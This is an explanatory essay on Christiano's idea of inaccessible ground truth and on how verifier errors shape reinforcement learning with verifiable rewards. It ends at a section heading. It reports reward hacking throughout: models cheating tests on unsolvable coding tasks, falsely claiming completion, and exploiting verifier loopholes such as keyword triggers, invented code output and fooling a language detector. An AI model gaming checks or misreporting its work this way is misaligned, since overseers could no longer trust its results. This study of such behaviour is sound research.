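# Accessible and inaccessible ground truth as a basis for training AI systems

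## What does it mean for ground truth to be accessible?

In machine learning, ground truth is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone can find it out. It is accessible when people can find it out, compare it with a model's output, and use the difference to improve the model. When ground truth is inaccessible, they have to train the model on something else, and the model may then learn something other than what they wanted. Paul Christiano introduced the terms "accessible" and "inaccessible" in *Inaccessible Information* (2020).

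Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Every time Alice speaks, developers can check the prediction against her words, so recording more of her conversations provides more training data. A model that predicts her well may contain a detailed representation of her thoughts, because her thoughts cause her words. But nobody can compare that representation with the thoughts themselves, and the model may be unable to put it into words. The ground truth about what Alice is thinking is therefore inaccessible, unlike the ground truth about what she will say, even though a model may need to represent most of what she is thinking to predict her words at all.

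### How a score trains a model

Suppose some engineers want a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. They do not know how to write down the rules, so they label many photographs by hand and run a neural network on them. The network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each photograph, a procedure scores the network's answer against the label, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough rounds, the network usually labels new photographs correctly too. The essay *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes this method as a search in which the engineers set up a wide space of possible programs and a way of evaluating them, then look for one that the evaluation ranks highly.

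A training signal is any score or label that changes a model in this way. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers or actions instead of copying labels. The score is a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. A verifier is the program, model or person that checks whether an output is correct.

Only the score enters this loop, not the target itself. If the score measures a proxy, something measurable that merely tends to accompany the target, training improves the proxy. *Verifiability*, by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, lists the time people spend watching videos among the things AI systems can learn to optimise very well, next to mathematics and code. A server can log viewing time to the second, but its logs don't show whether viewers were glad afterwards that they had spent the time.

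Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Programming gives the clearest cases, because automatic tests are usually used to judge whether code works. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) collects figures that two AI companies published about models then at the frontier. On coding tasks that had no solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples.

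The same *Reply* illustrates the problem with inaccessible facts through a thought experiment. In a world with machine learning but without Newton's mechanics, astronomers record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a network to predict them. This works because they can check each prediction against the next night's observations and correct the network. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, but they cannot read the laws of gravity off the network's weights. They could train the network to write an explanation alongside each prediction, but to score the explanations for correctness they would need the laws they are looking for. They can only score whether an explanation is short and sounds plausible, so they would get a network that is good at writing short, plausible explanations.

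One reader of the essay doubted its assumption that the network must have found Newton's laws. Ancient astronomers predicted the sky fairly well with quite different models. More generally, a model that has predicted accurately so far may have learned the truth, or it may have learned something else that also fits the data.

### Christiano's definition

Christiano defines accessible information by two rules. A fact is accessible if people can check it themselves using other facts that are already accessible. A fact is also accessible if the simplest model that supplies some accessible facts supplies it too. The accessible facts are the smallest set closed under both rules, and all other facts are inaccessible.

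"Closed" means that applying the rules to the set never leads outside it. The set can be built in stages, starting with what people can observe without relying on anything else. The next stages add the facts those observations allow them to check, then whatever a simple model of all this produces as a by-product, then whatever the new facts make it possible to check, and so on until a round adds nothing. "Smallest" excludes facts whose only support is each other. For example, if a company's ledger and stock records would each confirm the other, but nobody can check either one independently, both stay outside the set.

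Ground truth can be checked indirectly. For example, a randomised experiment can give at least a probabilistic answer about what Alice would do under certain conditions. But if nobody can create those conditions, the ground truth is not accessible. Christiano acknowledges that checkability is a matter of degree, but for simplicity he counts ground truth as accessible if anyone can test it even once during training.

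Transfer could occur, for example, in a model trained to predict what will happen over the next minute, hour or day. If the simplest model that does this is an accurate physical simulation, the same simulation may also predict the next month or year without further training. Christiano calls this kind of transfer "dicey" and does not claim to know whether long-range predictions are accessible. They could be accessible only through transfer, because training will end before the year has passed.

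In a reply to a reader, Christiano sketched a stricter version, which he warned was "more formal but less correct". He treated each question as a function $f$ that returns an answer for every possible world, so "How heavy is Neptune?" returns one number in the actual world and other numbers elsewhere. For a chosen way $R$ of writing questions as inputs, he took the simplest function that maps $R(f)$ to the true answer for every accessible question $f$. A further question $f^*$ is accessible by transfer if some input $r^*$ makes this same function return the true answer to $f^*$. The definition is flawed because, when the answer is a single number such as Neptune's weight, some input will produce it by accident, and this shouldn't count as the model supplying the answer.

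### The last mile

Transfer often fails because predicting Alice's words doesn't require every step needed to describe her thoughts. It may require nearly all of them, but it leaves out what Christiano calls the "last mile". For example, some numbers in the model track Alice's mood. To answer a question about her mood, the model also needs a way to find those numbers and turn them into a sentence a person can understand. It doesn't need this to predict her words, so the simplest good predictor will lack it.

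People, too, are often sure of something but can say little to support it except that similar hunches have been right before. For example, they may believe that a colleague dislikes them, that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards will fall before another. Christiano worries more about this kind of knowledge than about scientific theories, which are usually simple enough to state.

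Trainers can learn some of what Alice thinks indirectly, by asking what she would say if a friend pressed her or if she had drunk two glasses of wine. But these questions are about her words. Trainers cannot easily train a model directly to describe her thoughts, because they have no correct descriptions to compare with the model's. Rewarding descriptions that sound right may produce an approval predictor, a model that answers with whatever it expects the trainer to accept.

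Even an honest translation of what a model represents may leave out important information, because humans may lack the concepts to express it. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later explanation of Christiano's idea, gives the example of Alice, who is coughing because of exotic nanobots that the model represents but human medicine has no concept of. The nearest human description is that Alice is sick, which is true but omits the cause, the information her doctors would most want. According to the essay, Christiano thinks such losses may be tolerable as long as people can still learn the consequences, such as what the nanobots will do to them.

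### Ten neighbouring pairs

Christiano illustrates the definition with ten pairs of related questions. In each pair, people can check the answer to one question but mostly cannot check the answer to the other. The third column below sorts the pairs into categories that are not in the post, and several pairs could reasonably fit a different one.

| Accessible | Probably inaccessible | Why the neighbour resists checking |
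|---|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? | Hidden state; perhaps no fact at all where her thoughts are unsettled |
| What is on my financial statement? | How much money do I really have? | Hidden state, and a counterfactual: what would happen if I tried to spend it |
| Am I coughing? | What is happening with my immune system? | Hidden state; cost, since each test shows only a part |
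| How will senators vote? | What alliances and agreements exist in the senate? | Hidden state; a vague standard for what counts as an alliance |
| What do I see on my computer screen? | Is my computer compromised? | Hidden state, which an intruder may be disguising |
| What is this company's market price? | How valuable is its intellectual property really? | Counterfactual (what it would earn in other hands); a vague standard |
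| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does this component have hard-to-observe damage? | Cost: looking may mean taking the machine apart |
| What does the news show me from 5,000 miles away? | What is actually happening there? | Cost of going to look; hidden state behind every report |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? | Cost where each step allows a check; a vague standard where it rests on weighing evidence |
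| What will happen tomorrow? | What will happen in a year? | Delay |

These obstacles call for different remedies. Developers can wait for delayed answers and pay for expensive ones, although they may run out of patience or money before training ends. Better instruments sometimes reveal hidden states, and physicians today can check a good deal about the immune system that they couldn't a century ago. A counterfactual about one particular case can never be fully checked. An experiment can show what happens on average to people who get a treatment, but not what would have happened to a particular patient without it. When the standard is vague, someone has to decide what the question means.

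The compromised computer is worse than the others in that an intruder, unlike a cracked component, will try to keep the screen looking exactly as it would on a healthy machine. Looking at the screen for longer therefore brings the owner no closer to the answer. The same difficulty arises wherever a person or a trained system gains from a favourable reading.

### Working through one pair

The question about money seems the easiest of the ten to check, and most people answer it by reading their bank statement. The statement shows a balance, but not whether the document is genuine or the bank's records are accurate. Logging in from a second device guards against a forged page on the first, but it can't reveal an error in the bank's records, because both pages draw on them. Buying a coffee shows that the account can cover a coffee today, but not that it can cover a payment ten thousand times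 larger, which a limit, a freeze or another person with signing rights might block.

Withdrawing everything would answer most of that, but it would also change the situation the question was about, and it wouldn't reveal the owner's debts. A credit report lists the debts that lenders registered, but not a guarantee signed for a cousin or a tax bill still in the post. If the owner's wealth includes a house or a share in a family firm, "how much" also depends on how quickly they would have to sell, which is left open in the question.

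All of these observations are accessible, and together they narrow the answer a great deal. Someone with an ordinary bank account loses very little by relying on the statement alone. But the balance becomes a less reliable measure of wealth when a system is trained to increase it. A model rewarded for a higher balance can take out a loan, which raises the balance immediately without making the owner richer. Christiano describes such moves as accepting inaccessible losses for an accessible gain. His examples include leaking critical information and alienating an important ally, which also wouldn't appear on the statement.

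### What makes a task easy to verify

Christiano's definition sorts facts into two groups. Anyone building a training signal also needs to know how hard an answer is to check, and this can vary between answers to the same question. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of when language models give in to a user who pushes a wrong answer, treats the difficulty of verification as a property of the claim, not the task. In a logic puzzle about who owns which pet, one clue may be enough to rule out that the Dane owns the dog, while ruling out another owner may take several clues together. The study measures difficulty by the smallest number of clues that refute the pushed answer. A wrong answer to a common factual question can be refuted by looking it up, and a wrong solution to a system of equations can be refuted by substituting it into one equation that it fails to satisfy. Answers to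 open questions can't be checked at all. Confirming an answer can take more work than refuting one, because a correct solution has to satisfy every equation.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of producing it. A Sudoku takes long to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. People can shift this balance by doing work in advance. An answer key makes any competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests spares a reviewer from reading the code. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and breaks verifiability down into five properties:

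1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: one can rank solutions to a problem by how good they are, beyond merely passing or failing them.

The question "What will happen in a year?" has the first and fourth properties, but its answer is very slow to arrive. Karpathy gives a similar list from the learner's side, saying that the environment must allow fresh attempts, allow many of them, and reward each one automatically. Alice's conversations don't fully meet these requirements because nobody can return her to the same moment and try a different remark. A model can therefore learn to predict her from recordings far more easily than it can practise talking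 to her.

Wei's first property, universal agreement on what is good, is somewhat suspect because people can all agree and still be wrong, as when an incorrect argument convinces everyone. The evidence for the law is also weaker than it looks. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them, but also that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If hard-to-verify tasks rarely become benchmarks, we can learn little from solved benchmarks about how well models do on those tasks.

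*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for AI systems, gives a more practical test for vague standards. Two experts read the description of a task, and each writes a program to check solutions. If the description is complete, any solution that passes one program should pass the other. "Make this game more fun" would fail this test, and the guide tells readers to reject such tasks.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

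Much valuable work would fail that test. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Working out what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task. Perhaps surprisingly, so is saying whether a photograph contains a bus, because hardly anyone could write down what makes the answer right.

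Labelling buses causes no trouble in training, because people recognise a bus without needing a definition. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If judges err at random, their errors largely cancel over thousands of labels, and a model trained on those labels can end up more accurate than any single judge. But if the judges all err in the same direction, the model learns their error, and more labels reinforce it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected the mistake. Physicists changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues note that this sort of correction works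 best where hypotheses are easy to test.

A question can be fuzzy, inaccessible, or both. Whether a computer is compromised can have a definite answer, one that any two experts would agree on if they could see everything, and still be inaccessible to the owner. The bus example is fuzzy but accessible. Hard-to-supervise tasks are those where the standard is unclear and asking people, the obvious substitute for a standard, is also misleading.

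### Two objections

One reader who replied to Christiano's post questioned why his definition counts whatever the simplest model outputs as accessible, since that model might give true answers wherever someone checks and misleading answers everywhere else. Christiano answered that transfer counts only when it succeeds. Neptune's weight, for example, becomes accessible if a model gives the correct figure, or at least gives answers that are real evidence about it, but not if the model gives a figure of 100 kilograms.

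The reader accepted this but objected that a correct transfer is of little use if nobody can tell it from an incorrect one, and so is in a sense inaccessible too. This seems right, and it shows a limit of the definition. The rule of transfer describes only what a model will output, so a fact can be accessible in Christiano's sense even when the people reading the output have no good reason to trust it. They would need separate evidence that transfer is likely to work, such as experiments in which the researchers know answers that they withhold from the model.

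Another reader objected that "inaccessible" covers both what is hard to learn and what has no unique answer. If it is truly impossible to tell what Alice is thinking, this reader argued, then the idea of a single thing she is really thinking probably fits reality badly. On this view, people want an AI system to give a relevant and useful description of her, and there may be several.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this distinction a mathematical form. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the target output. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain $Y$ is before anyone sees the prompt, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The share removed is the task's reliability ceiling, which no model can exceed if it sees only the prompt:

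$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}, \qquad 1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The shortfall from perfect reliability has two parts. The resolvable part, $\delta_r$, comes from missing information that someone could supply, such as the result of a further medical test. The subjective part, $\delta_u$, comes from matters with no fixed value, such as taste. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both are zero, as in arithmetic; ideally verifiable if only $\delta_u$ is zero, as in diagnosis; and unverifiable if $\delta_u$ is above zero, as in creative writing.

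Suppose four outputs are equally likely and the prompt rules out two. Then $H(Y)$ is 2 bits, $I(X;Y)$ is 1 bit, and the ceiling is one half. If the two remaining outputs are the capitals of two countries and the user has one country in mind, one question to the user closes the gap, so the whole gap is $\delta_r$. If they are two endings for a poem and nothing settles which is better, the whole gap is $\delta_u$. Because the ceiling is the same in both cases, we have to decide whether a missing answer exists before applying the formula.

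Majumdar looks for the difference in benchmark results. On most writing benchmarks, the best models' scores are similar and well below the maximum, whereas on the mathematics benchmarks where the best models' scores are similar, they are close to perfect. A permanent subjective gap in writing could explain this pattern, but so could noisy graders or a weakness shared by the leading models.

Majumdar also uses "verifiable" in a special sense, to mean that the input, together with any missing context, determines the output. This is a weaker condition than someone being able to check the output. For example, a computer program and its input determine whether the program will ever stop running, but no general method can work out the answer. Most of Christiano's hidden states are ideally verifiable in this sense, including the compromised computer, but that doesn't help the owner find out that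 the computer is compromised.

The objection still matters in practice. When an answer is expensive to find, trainers can spend more money to find it. But if they ask whether Alice really enjoyed a party she had mixed feelings about, spending more will get them more labels that disagree. They can make progress by asking a question that has an answer instead, such as what Alice would say about the party a week later. Her reply would settle the new question, but the trainers would still have to argue that it was the right one to ask.

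## How does a check become a reward, and how accurate must it be?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 to an answer that passes a check and 0 to one that fails. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. These checks make mistakes, and the damage depends more on the pattern of the mistakes than on their number. Training can still work even with a poor verifier if the mistakes are random, but a low error rate can ruin it if the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

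### One training step

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several of the model's answers to the same question. Suppose the question is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The model writes eight answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Two end in the correct result, 79.637, and six do not, so the verifier returns two 1s and six 0s. The mean reward $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.433. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which measures how far its reward $r_i$ lies above or below that of the group:

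$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Practical versions also limit how much one step can change the model, and some penalise it for differing too much from its starting point.

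| Answers that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a pass more strongly when passes are rare in its group, and a group in which every answer gets the same reward provides no training signal. Every word of an answer gets that answer's advantage, so if two mistakes cancel out and produce a correct result, the training step reinforces both mistakes. Whether the final answer is right and whether the reasoning is right are therefore another pair of neighbouring targets, and this reward trains only the one that the verifier checks.

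### When the verifier errs

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. Their difference, J = TPR − FPR, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than correct ones.

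Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to GRPO. Let $q$ be the share of all answers that pass, so that the reward has mean $q$ and standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, a correct answer has an expected advantage of (TPR − $q$)/σ and a wrong one (FPR − $q$)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first removes $q$:

$$E[A \mid \text{correct}] - E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

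Suppose 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong answers pass, and half of all answers are wrong. Then J is 0.6, $q$ is 0.6 and σ is 0.49, so the gap is about 1.22. With a perfect verifier, J would be 1 and σ would be 0.5, so the gap would be 2. The faulty verifier still pushes the model towards correct answers, but only about 60% as strongly as a perfect one would.

To follow this push over many steps, Rad and colleagues write $p$ for the share of wrong answers and η for the size of each step. In the simplest case, with one way of being right and one way of being wrong, $p$ changes at the rate

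$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. If J is zero, the expected change is zero and the model changes only by chance. If J is negative, wrong answers eventually displace correct ones. For positive J, Rad and colleagues conclude that verifier errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, so a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps to get there. This holds only without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the model settles at an intermediate accuracy where penalty and reward balance, and a worse verifier permanently lowers that accuracy.

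They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems in groups of eight answers. A set of tests supplied the true verdicts, and they flipped some of these at random before using them as rewards. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. The last column shows how many of 594 other problems the model then solved on the first attempt.

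| TPR | FPR | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The claim about the final outcome of training remains open, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped and nobody continued them to see whether they would catch up.

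The two verifiers with J = 0.3 also gave different results, and the formula helps explain why. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the strict verifier, which rejects most correct answers but accepts no wrong ones, gives a gap of about 1.56. The lenient verifier, which accepts all correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, gives a gap of about 0.68, because its rewards vary much more for reasons unrelated to correctness. The strict verifier's lead in the experiment was modest, perhaps because many of its groups provide no training signal. On a question of average difficulty, nearly three quarters of its groups of eight would contain no passing answer.

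To estimate J, trainers need a sample of answers whose correctness someone has established independently. No such sample exists for an inaccessible target, so the trainers cannot tell which of the three regimes they are in.

### How a rare loophole takes over

J is an average over all the wrong answers a model currently gives, and training changes which ones it gives. As a hypothetical example, suppose the verifier above also has a loophole, one kind of wrong answer that always passes. At the start, 50% of answers are correct, 49.9% are ordinary wrong answers and 0.1% use the loophole. J is still 0.60 to two decimals.

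Assume that each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to its expected advantage, an idealised rule that Rad and colleagues also discuss. With training time τ in suitable units, each kind then has a weight equal to its starting share times $e^{\text{pass rate} \times \tau}$:

$$0.5\,e^{0.9\tau} \quad \text{(correct)}, \qquad 0.499\,e^{0.3\tau} \quad \text{(ordinary wrong)}, \qquad 0.001\,e^{\tau} \quad \text{(loophole)}$$

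Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the shares.

| Time τ | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Loophole | J | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 10 | 99.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.12 | 90% |
| 30 | 96.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | −0.10 | 90% |
| 62 | 50.4% | 0.0% | 49.6% | −0.10 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | −0.10 | 100% |

Correct answers and answers that use the loophole both become more common at first, replacing ordinary wrong answers. As the ordinary wrong answers disappear, nearly all the remaining wrong answers use the loophole, so the false positive rate climbs towards 1. J crosses zero at about τ = 11, when correct answers peak at 99.3%. The average reward never falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress throughout.

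The loophole overtakes correct answers here because it passes every time, while correct answers pass only 90% of the time. If all correct answers passed, the two would grow at the same rate and correct answers would keep their lead of 500 to 1. But a model can't produce correct answers at will. If working through the sum gives the right result 20% of the time, that approach passes only 20% of the time even under a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, so training would favor a loophole that always passes by a wide margin.

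The calculation also assumes that answers exploiting the loophole keep appearing. If one answer in a thousand exploited it, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers would include such an answer, and a real model might stop producing them before training had reinforced the behavior.

### Planting loopholes on purpose

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tried this by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums like the one above. A program can compute the exact results of these sums, but the researchers built errors into the verifier. The table shows the share of new sums that each model then solved at the first attempt.

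| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did little harm, although randomly rejecting half of all correct answers left OLMo about 13 points lower after the same number of steps. Models rewarded for the keyword "Certainly" put it at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. They stopped improving once nearly every answer passed, because models can't learn from identical rewards. Models rewarded for the keyword "python" began writing Python-like code and made up its output without running it.

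The effect of a trigger therefore depends on the behaviour that comes with it. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given to the answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest. They then used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, in one training run each. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the run with "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start, OLMo learned to repeat its instructions and ended with an accuracy of 2%. Phrases with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly faded. For example, "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of answers at first, and that run ended with an accuracy of 89%, close to clean training.

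This last result limits what the illustration can show. A rare loophole tied to bad answers may disappear before it increases the model's reward, even if it is far more common than one in a thousand. The starting model also matters. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole didn't harm it.

The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of these results. When the experimenters halved the range of accepted near misses, so that only answers on one side of the true value passed, the verifier made fewer errors at the start but the models ended up worse. A verifier that rejected every answer in English began with a false negative rate near 100% but only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo found a way to confuse the language detector. A model can learn to avoid false negatives and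 still be rewarded for correct answers, but with false positives it may no longer need to answer correctly.

With a perfect verifier on one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

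*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. The survey relies on Rad and colleagues for random errors and on Egashira and colleagues for exploitable ones. It uses the distinction to reconcile two papers with contradictory titles.

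One of them, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is optimistic. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers at once. Reversing 20% of groups lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point on average, though the loss could be almost 3 points given the uncertainty. Reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points, and at 40% it fell substantially. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage into its negative, so when 20% of groups are reversed, they cancel the push from another 20%, and 60% of the expected push remains.

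Reversing the results of individual answers did more damage than reversing whole groups. At a rate of only 10%, it lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups, though the 0.863 figure comes from only two runs. GRPO's arithmetic may explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group fail and an error reverses the whole group, all eight are marked as passing and the model learns nothing from them, whereas an error that reverses just one result gives that wrong answer an advantage of 2.65.

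In the pessimistic paper, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang studied wrong entries in the answer key. Earlier researchers had trained a mathematics model on a key made up of a model's own mistakes and reported a surprisingly small drop in performance. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of these supposed mistakes were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers. When they removed the correct entries and trained on the rest, the model scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics benchmark than a model trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Methods designed to correct for noisy rewards did not help.

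Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key fails the right answer every time and passes one particular wrong answer every time, so J is negative for that question however high it is on average. When the key comes from the model's own mistakes, the wrong answer that passes is one the model already tends to give. Real answer keys contain many such errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples scored 5 to 12% lower than models trained on the corrected ones.

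The survey's distinction explains most, but not all, of these results. The survey cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's score by less than 4 points, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. At 30%, J is 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also note that the theoretical analysis of random errors has no counterpart for errors that a model can exploit.

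### Why some answers must succeed

A model learns nothing from a question that it never answers correctly, even if the verifier is perfect. All eight rewards are 0, so their mean and every advantage are also 0. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls a question "zero-hit" when no sampled answer passes. The equation from *Rate or Fate?* has the same consequence, since a share of wrong answers that starts at exactly 1 stays there. Very rare success is almost as bad. A model that is right 1% of the time produces a correct answer in about 8% of its groups of eight, and one that is right 0.01% of the time does so in fewer than one group in a thousand.

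Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this barrier with a puzzle that is trivial to check. Ten branches, each ten points long, spread out from a centre, and the model must list the points on the way to the end of a given branch. A small Qwen model never solved it, even when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or with three methods meant for sparse rewards. Two of these three methods score intermediate steps by how much they improve the chance of finishing correctly, so they don't help when every attempt to finish fails. Using a stronger model to finish the attempts did produce step scores, but the small model still didn't learn the task.

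When half of the training puzzles were easier ones, with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve these and then the hard ones, with no change to the algorithm. Puzzles that were too easy did not help. When the added puzzles had two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the hard ones before answering. Prakash and Buvanesh found that mixing in all the available difficulties removed the need to guess which would help, though they tested this on one kind of puzzle and one model.

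*VeriGate* (2026) proposes another remedy, in which a second model scores the individual steps of an answer, but only when the verifier gives no signal. This reduced the number of questions stuck at zero faster than GRPO alone. But the step scores are a proxy, and when they fully replaced the verifier, the model learned to write what the scorer rated highly.

Training can also suffer when a model solves nearly every question, because verifier errors can then dominate the remaining signal, according to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a small language model was trained. If all eight answers to a question are correct but the verifier rejects one for its formatting, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and the model can learn only about formatting from the group. The developers therefore kept choosing questions that were hard for the current model but still solvable.

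### Comparing answers with a reference

Most verifiers for short answers check whether an answer matches a reference, which is too strict when a correct answer can take many forms. If a model predicts that Alice will say "I can't come tonight" and she says "I won't make it this evening", a program that compares the words will reject a good prediction. The same problem arises in mathematics when one answer is written as 1/2 and the other as 0.5. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58% of correct answers.

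Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, replaced the rules with a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response being graded, and judges whether the two answers match. This is easier than judging an answer unaided, because an expert has already supplied the correct answer. On 500 examples, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. The researchers then used 160,000 of its verdicts to train a verifier a tenth of its size. The reward was the probability that this verifier gave to "match", which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

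They tried this on university exam questions from 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics, after removing the multiple-choice options. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 15.0% accuracy. Training with exact matching raised this to 24.2%, and training with the small verifier's graded scores raised it to 31.2%. With yes-or-no verdicts from the same verifier, the model reached 27.3%, so grading accounts for more than half of the gain over exact matching. These figures come from a simpler algorithm than GRPO, but GRPO gave similar results, with 22.6% for exact matching and 30.3% for the verifier.

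More data widened the difference. As the number of training questions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching. When the verifier was a model of the same small size without the special training, accuracy fell to 10.9%, below the starting point. Su and colleagues attribute such failures to small models giving correct answers too low a probability.

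The size of the improvement is uncertain because the large Qwen model whose verdicts trained the verifier appears also to have graded the final test. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning what this grader accepts. In a comparison that used the same algorithm throughout, the verifier's lead over exact matching was 3.7 points on the exam questions, 2.3 on other general benchmarks and 1.0 on mathematics benchmarks. The reference answers in the exam set were only about four words long, so the agreement with human annotators may not extend to long arguments or proofs.

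A better comparison reduces false negatives, but it still needs a reference. Experts had written one for each exam question. A recording can provide one for what Alice says next, but not for what she thinks.

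## What do proof checkers and software tests leave unchecked?

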